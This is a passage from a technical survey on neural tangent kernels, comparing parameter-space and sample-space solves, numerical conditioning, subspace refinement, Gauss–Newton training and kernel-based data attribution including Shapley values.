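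In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) make a stronger claim about a larger model. They conclude that LLaMA-3-8B fine-tunes in the kernel regime because the mean weight drift stayed below 0.011 in every group of parameters. Small drift is not enough to establish this. An average change of 0.01 in each of eight billion weights adds up to a distance of at least about 900, and the kernel regime depends on how much the gradients change over that distance. In the RoBERTa experiment, the SST-2 weights moved only 0.29 at the strongest setting, yet the KL divergence was still 0.32. Kowsher and Chen describe their kernel analysis as a guide to designing a training method, not an exact account of fine-tuning, and the method's good results do not depend on the model being in the kernel regime.

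*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites work by Malladi and colleagues as evidence that language-model fine-tuning is nearly linear. But *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* notes that this work found linear behaviour only in some cases, and that a meaningful prompt was critical.

### Fine-tuning that departs from its linearisation

Trained networks differ more clearly from kernel predictors in experiments on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning consistently gave CLIP models higher accuracy on individual tasks than either fine-tuning the linearised model or linearising a model after ordinary fine-tuning.

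Fine-tuning the linearised model tests how well the pretrained gradients work as features when the weight change is optimised for them. This is close to the test missing from the superconductivity study, because the features are fixed before any training on the new task. Linearising after fine-tuning keeps the real network's weight change and tests whether the Taylor expansion is still accurate there. A loss of accuracy in both tests means that the pretrained features are not quite sufficient and that the real model's accuracy depends partly on changes in its gradients.

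The gap between ordinary and linear fine-tuning shrinks as the CLIP models grow. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* attributes this to the larger number of parameters, which should keep a model closer to its tangent kernel. That fits the theory, but better pretrained features could produce the same trend, because methods have less room to differ if a large model is already close to the highest achievable accuracy before fine-tuning. Comparing outputs as well as accuracies would help separate these explanations, since two classifiers that are each 95% accurate can still disagree on up to 10% of the images.

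The CLIP and RoBERTa results are hard to compare directly because CLIP learns from images and text together, while the RoBERTa experiments train only small LoRA matrices. Both models still depart measurably from linear behaviour in ordinary fine-tuning, so a pretrained starting point does not by itself justify replacing the model with its tangent kernel.

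## Computing in parameter space or sample space

Solving for p weights and solving for n sample coefficients give the same predictions in exact arithmetic. The two methods can differ greatly in time and memory, and on a real computer, rounding error can also make their predictions differ.

### The cost of a direct solve

A direct solver forms the matrix of the linear system and then factorises it. In parameter space, forming ΦᵀΦ takes about np² operations, factorising it takes about p³, and the matrix has p² entries. In sample space, forming ΦΦᵀ takes about n²p operations, factorising it takes about n³, and the matrix has n² entries. For a network with ten million weights and ten thousand training examples, this gives:

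| | Parameter space | Sample space |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entries in the matrix | 10¹⁴ | 10⁸ |
| Memory at 4 bytes per entry | 400 terabytes | 400 megabytes |
| Operations to form the matrix | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁵ |
| Operations to factorise it | 10²¹ | 10¹² |

In sample space, almost all of the computation goes into the inner products of gradients rather than the solve. The design matrix Φ has 10¹¹ entries, which would take up 400 gigabytes, but a program doesn't have to store them all at once. It can compute the gradients for a block of examples, fill in the corresponding block of K and discard the gradients. Jnini and Vella (2025) build their kernel matrices this way in *Dual Natural Gradient Descent for Scalable Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*.

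When there are more examples than weights, solving in parameter space takes less computation. When there are very many of both, neither solve is practical. Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, estimate that computing the tangent kernel of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet would take at least 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The kernel would have 1.69 × 10¹² entries and take up about 7 terabytes. This kernel is for a single output, and the exact kernel for all 1,000 classes would have a million times as many entries.

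### Predictions without the training data

The kernel formula k(x)ᵀα requires the kernel values between a new input x and every training input. For a finite network, computing b = Φᵀα once avoids this. With α held fixed, b is the gradient of Σᵢ αᵢf(xᵢ; θ) with respect to the weights at θ₀, so one backward pass over the training set computes it without storing Φ. The correction φ(x)ᵀb is then the derivative of the network's output in the direction b, which automatic differentiation computes in a single forward pass.

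Storing the correction as a weight change requires p extra numbers, as many as the network has weights, but it can save a lot of time. In a test with 8,000 training points, *Linearized subspace refinement framework to expose hidden accuracy in trained neural networks* reports that predictions took 0.714 seconds with the kernel formula and 0.0012 seconds with a stored weight change. The network alone took 0.0003 seconds. This method can't be used with the infinite-width kernel, because its b would have infinitely many entries.

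### Solvers that never form the matrix

The conjugate gradient method solves (K + λI)α = r using only products of the matrix with vectors. Jnini and Vella compute each product in three steps:

1. A backward pass gives u = Φᵀv.
2. A forward-mode pass gives Φu, which equals Kv.
3. Adding λv completes the product.

Each iteration takes on the order of np operations and does not require storing Φ or K. An iteration in parameter space needs the same two passes in the opposite order, so the choice of space matters much less than it does for direct solves.

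The number of iterations can grow like the square root of the condition number of K + λI. This condition number is (s₁² + λ)/(sₙ² + λ), where s₁ and sₙ are the largest and smallest singular values of Φ, so a small penalty λ can make the method very slow. Jnini and Vella speed it up with a Nyström approximation, which selects a few training points and projects every gradient onto the span of those points' gradients. This gives a low-rank approximation of K that takes little compute to obtain. Rescaling the system with the approximate inverse of K + λI built from it removes much of the spread between the largest eigenvalues and the rest. The approximation changes the speed of convergence but not the solution.

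Iterative solvers can still leave large errors in practice. The subspace-refinement study ran Adam and L-BFGS for up to a million iterations on the least-squares problem of a linearised network. Both stopped improving at errors orders of magnitude above those of a direct solve restricted to 1,000 directions. In a related test, L-BFGS did almost as badly in double precision as in single precision, so the cause was probably slow convergence rather than rounding.

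### When rounding breaks the equality

The eigenvalues of K are the squared singular values of Φ, so forming K squares the condition number. A condition number of 10⁴ is usually harmless in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, but its square, 10⁸, is not.

Suppose two training examples have features (1, 10⁻⁴, 0) and (1, 0, 10⁻⁴), with r = (1, −1) and λ = 10⁻⁸. The singular values of Φ are about 1.41 and 10⁻⁴, so its condition number is about 14,000. The diagonal entries of K + λI are 1 + 2 × 10⁻⁸, which single precision rounds to 1. The off-diagonal entries are also 1, so the sample-space solve fails because the stored matrix has no inverse. The parameter-space solve gives the correct b = (0, 5000, −5000), because the small features have their own rows and columns in ΦᵀΦ.

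Parameter space has no general advantage here. If we rotate the features so that every column mixes large and small values, ΦᵀΦ loses the same information. A safer method is to stack √λI under Φ to represent the penalty and solve the resulting least-squares problem without forming ΦᵀΦ or ΦΦᵀ, for example by QR factorisation.

A larger penalty also improves the conditioning, since the condition number of K + λI is at most 1 + s₁²/λ. In single precision, the solution is likely to become inaccurate once λ falls to around 10⁻⁷ times the largest eigenvalue of K. The ridgeless limit is therefore the hardest case numerically.

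### Correcting a trained network in a subspace

*Linearized subspace refinement framework to expose hidden accuracy in trained neural networks* measures how much this matters. Its test network had six hidden layers of 128 neurons and about 83,000 weights, and was trained on noise-free data to learn the function sin(πx)sin(πy). After training, its mean squared test error was 6.9 × 10⁻⁶.

The study then linearises the network at its trained weights and fits the remaining errors in two ways. The first is unpenalised regression with the full empirical tangent kernel. The second, subspace refinement, uses random probes to approximate the 1,000 weight directions with the largest singular values. It then fits their coefficients by least squares, using QR factorisation, without forming K.

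| Correction | Precision | Solve time | Test error after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subspace, 1,000 directions | Single | 2.0 s | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Subspace, 1,000 directions | Double | 14.0 s | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Full kernel | Single | 2.7 s | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Full kernel | Double | 15.5 s | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

In single precision, the full-kernel correction made the network more than 100 times worse. Rounding must be the cause, because the full kernel had a higher training error than the subspace method in both precisions. This would be impossible in exact arithmetic, since the full kernel includes every direction in the subspace.

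Adding a ridge penalty helped only a little. In single precision, every tested λ from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² made the network worse. The best value, λ = 0.1, reduced the test error to 3.0 × 10⁻⁶, less than half the original. Double precision gave almost the same error at λ = 0.1, but at λ = 0.01 its error was less than a hundredth of the single-precision error. With noise-free data there is little reason to shrink the correction, so a penalty large enough to stabilise the solve also removes most of the benefit.

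Subspace refinement both avoids forming K and drops the weakest directions, so the experiment does not show which change matters more. A QR solve with all the gradients, or a kernel solve that discards small eigenvalues, would separate the two effects. Ridge regression shrinks every direction, whereas the subspace method fits the leading directions in full and ignores the others. The cutoff can also act as regularisation. In the study's test of inferring a material's conductivity from noisy temperature data, the number of directions selected by validation fell as the noise increased, reaching zero at the highest noise level.

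### Distilled kernels

Mahowald and colleagues attack the cost of the gradients themselves. They reduce a tangent kernel in three stages:

- They replace the training images with a much smaller synthetic set whose internal activations in the network resemble those of the real images. This cuts the number of gradients by a factor of 20 to 100.
- They project each gradient at random onto far fewer dimensions, which approximately preserves inner products.
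- They combine the remaining gradients into a few weighted sums, with weights from the kernel's eigenvectors.

Since Φᵀuⱼ = sⱼvⱼ, summing the gradients weighted by the entries of uⱼ, an eigenvector of K, produces one synthetic gradient along vⱼ, the corresponding direction in weight space. Mahowald and colleagues take eigenvectors from clusters of similar examples, then add directions that the clusters miss.

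Together, the stages reduce computation and storage by a factor of up to about 10⁵. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the 500 distilled images gave kernels in which 31 to 41 eigenvectors per class accounted for 95% of the variance. With five synthetic gradients per class output, the kernel predictor classified 76% of test images correctly and agreed with the original ResNet-18 network on 78%.

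The most compressed version still disagrees with the network on more than one image in five. It is also a compressed copy of a trained network, because the gradients come from the trained weights. The random projection becomes riskier as the penalty λ shrinks. Mahowald and colleagues give an error bound in which a relative error ε in the kernel can change predictions by an amount of order εκ₁/λ², where κ₁ is the kernel's largest eigenvalue. They call the bound very conservative.

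### A new ridge problem at every training step

A network that learns features has no single fixed kernel, but the push-through identity can still speed up its training. Let θₜ be the weights at step t, rₜ the current errors and Φₜ the current gradients on the training inputs. The damped Gauss–Newton method, also called Levenberg–Marquardt, changes the weights by the b that minimises

‖rₜ − Φₜb‖² + λ‖b‖².

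This is ridge regression on the network linearised at θₜ, so

b = Φₜᵀ(ΦₜΦₜᵀ + λI)⁻¹rₜ.

The method then recomputes the gradients at the new weights and solves a new ridge problem. Each penalty applies to the length of one step, not the total distance from θ₀, so the final network is generally not the ridge solution for any of the kernels used.

The earlier neuron, starting from a = w = 1 with one training example, x = 1 and y = 3, shows how much the kernel can change. Without damping, the first three steps take both weights to 2, 1.75 and then 1.732, close to the exact fit at √3. The tangent kernel at x = 1 goes from 2 to 8, 6.125 and then 6.0006. Every step is exact ridgeless kernel regression, even though the kernel triples over the run.

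Rende, Viteritti and colleagues (2023), in *A simple linear algebra identity to optimize Large-Scale Neural Network Quantum States*, train a network that takes a configuration of quantum spins and outputs the logarithm of the wave function. Physicists usually train such networks by stochastic reconfiguration. Each step has the same matrix form as a ridge solution, with centred gradients as features and centred energies in place of the residuals.

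The network had 267,720 weights, and each step used 6,000 sampled configurations. In parameter space, the matrix would have 7.2 × 10¹⁰ entries, and Rende and colleagues estimated that it would need over 1,000 gigabytes of memory. The push-through identity replaces it with a 12,000 × 12,000 matrix, which has two rows per sample because the network's output is complex-valued. Training took four days on twenty GPUs.

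The result was an energy of −0.497634 per site for a standard test problem, a 10 × 10 lattice with competing magnetic interactions. This was lower than all 16 earlier results the paper lists, though only by 0.000005. The paper acknowledges that Chen and Heyl later reached −0.497692 in a revised version of their own paper. Chen and Heyl derived their method differently, but they also solve a system whose size depends on the number of samples, so their lower energy is not evidence against working in sample space.

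**Differential equations.** Jnini and Vella train networks to satisfy a differential equation at sampled points. Residuals take the place of the training errors and measure how far the network is from satisfying the equation or its boundary conditions at each point. For a Poisson equation in 100,000 dimensions, the network had 12.8 million weights but each step used only 100 points, so the sample-space matrix was 100 × 100. The parameter-space matrix would have had 1.6 × 10¹⁴ entries.

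After 3,000 seconds on one GPU, the median relative error over ten runs was 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ for Adam, the best of the standard optimisers tested. A second-order correction for the curvature that linearisation ignores lowered the error to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. This correction adds little computation because it reuses the factorised matrix with a new right-hand side. With conjugate gradients on a ten-dimensional Poisson equation with 10,000 residuals, the error was half that of the best alternative.

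These comparisons test Gauss–Newton steps against other optimisers. None includes the same steps solved in parameter space, so the evidence that solving in sample space saves computation comes only from the operation count.

Jnini and Vella solve for the fitted changes η = Φb and then recover the step as b = Φᵀ(r − η)/λ. When λ is small, r and η may be almost equal, and dividing their difference by λ magnifies the rounding error. Solving for α and computing b = Φᵀα gives the same step in exact arithmetic and avoids the subtraction.

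Subspace refinement performs a similar solve once, after training, and keeps the linearised prediction instead of changing the weights. On four kinds of differential equation, with 300 instances of each, it reduced the average test error by factors of about 8 to 240, taking at most seven seconds per instance. Applying the weight change from the study's sin(πx)sin(πy) example to the real network reduced the loss slightly for very small steps, but the loss rose quickly as the steps grew. Gauss–Newton methods need damping or a search over step lengths because large steps can increase the loss in the same way.

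### Leaving out one training example

The sample coefficients also help trace a prediction back to the training data, a task known as data attribution. Deleting example i removes its term αᵢK(x, xᵢ) from the correction at x, but it also changes the other coefficients.

The effect of deletion follows from the original solve. Let A = K + λI, and let eᵢ be the leave-one-out residual, meaning rᵢ minus the prediction for example i from a fit to all the others. Now put example i back, but with that prediction as its target. The fit does not change, because it already matches the new target exactly. An example with zero error has coefficient zero, so the i-th entry of A⁻¹ times the new target vector is zero. The new target vector differs from r only in entry i, which is smaller by eᵢ. Therefore αᵢ − eᵢ[A⁻¹]ᵢᵢ = 0, and

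eᵢ = αᵢ / [(K + λI)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.

One factorisation thus gives all n leave-one-out residuals for a fixed λ. By the same argument, deleting example i lowers the correction at a new input x by eᵢ times the i-th entry of A⁻¹k(x).

In the neuron example with a bias, A = [[4, 5], [5, 10]], and the diagonal entries of its inverse are 2/3 and 4/15. With α = (2, −1), the leave-one-out residuals are 3 and −3.75. Refitting without each example in turn gives the same values. Without the first example, the only residual left to fit is 0, so the prediction for the first example is 0 and its leave-one-out residual is 3. Without the second, the remaining coefficient is 3/4, so the prediction for the second example is 5 · 3/4 = 3.75. The residual to be fitted there is 0, so the leave-one-out residual is −3.75.

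A third way to assign credit is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. It averages how much an example changes the result when it joins the training set, over every order in which the examples could join. For the correction of 1 at x = 3, the three measures disagree widely:

| Measure | First example | Second example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel term αᵢK(x, xᵢ) | 14 | −13 |
| Amount lost by deleting the example | 1 | −4.25 |
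| Shapley value | 3.125 | −2.125 |

The kernel terms are large because the two training gradients are similar and their contributions nearly cancel. Interpreting αᵢK(x, xᵢ) as the influence of example i would greatly exaggerate how much the prediction depends on either example.

### Shapley values for training data

Data Shapley applies this average to a model's performance on test data. Computing the values exactly requires fitting the model on every subset of the training set, and even estimates based on random orders need very many fits. An earlier method, FreeShap, replaces each round of fine-tuning with ridge regression on the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights, so each subset of size m requires solving an m × m linear system.

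*On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* speeds this up by using the push-through identity in the other direction. It approximates K by ΨΨᵀ, where Ψ has only q columns, and solves a q × q system for each subset. This replaces the original p gradient features with a much smaller set, derived from K, that all the subsets share.

In this study, a result counts as comparable to FreeShap if its average score over the top 20% of examples is at most 0.01 worse. By this standard, the largest speedup in choosing valuable training examples was 22-fold, for the language model BERT on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The speedup was only 1.4-fold for Llama-2 on a question-matching task. Some of the speedup comes from the estimator stopping earlier in each random order, which it does once a subset performs almost as well as the full set. The method can be slower than FreeShap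 if it uses too many columns.

An approximation that preserves predictions can still give the wrong Shapley values, because these depend on fits to many subsets of the data rather than one fit to all of it, and errors in the kernel need not cancel across the subsets. The study constructs datasets on which a random Nyström approximation very probably leaves the full-data prediction exactly unchanged but gives some examples substantially wrong values. In an experiment with BERT and 2,000 film-review excerpts, Nyström and a truncated eigendecomposition had similar prediction errors. As the rank increased, errors in the Shapley values fell steadily with the eigendecomposition but sometimes levelled off or rose with Nyström.

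The study also proves that the error in any one value is at most a constant times (1 + log n)/n times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the kernel error. The theorem assumes squared error and a penalty proportional to subset size, whereas the experiments use classification accuracy and a fixed penalty. The experiments also use FreeShap as the reference, so they test the low-rank approximation but not whether the values match those from repeatedly fine-tuning the real network.
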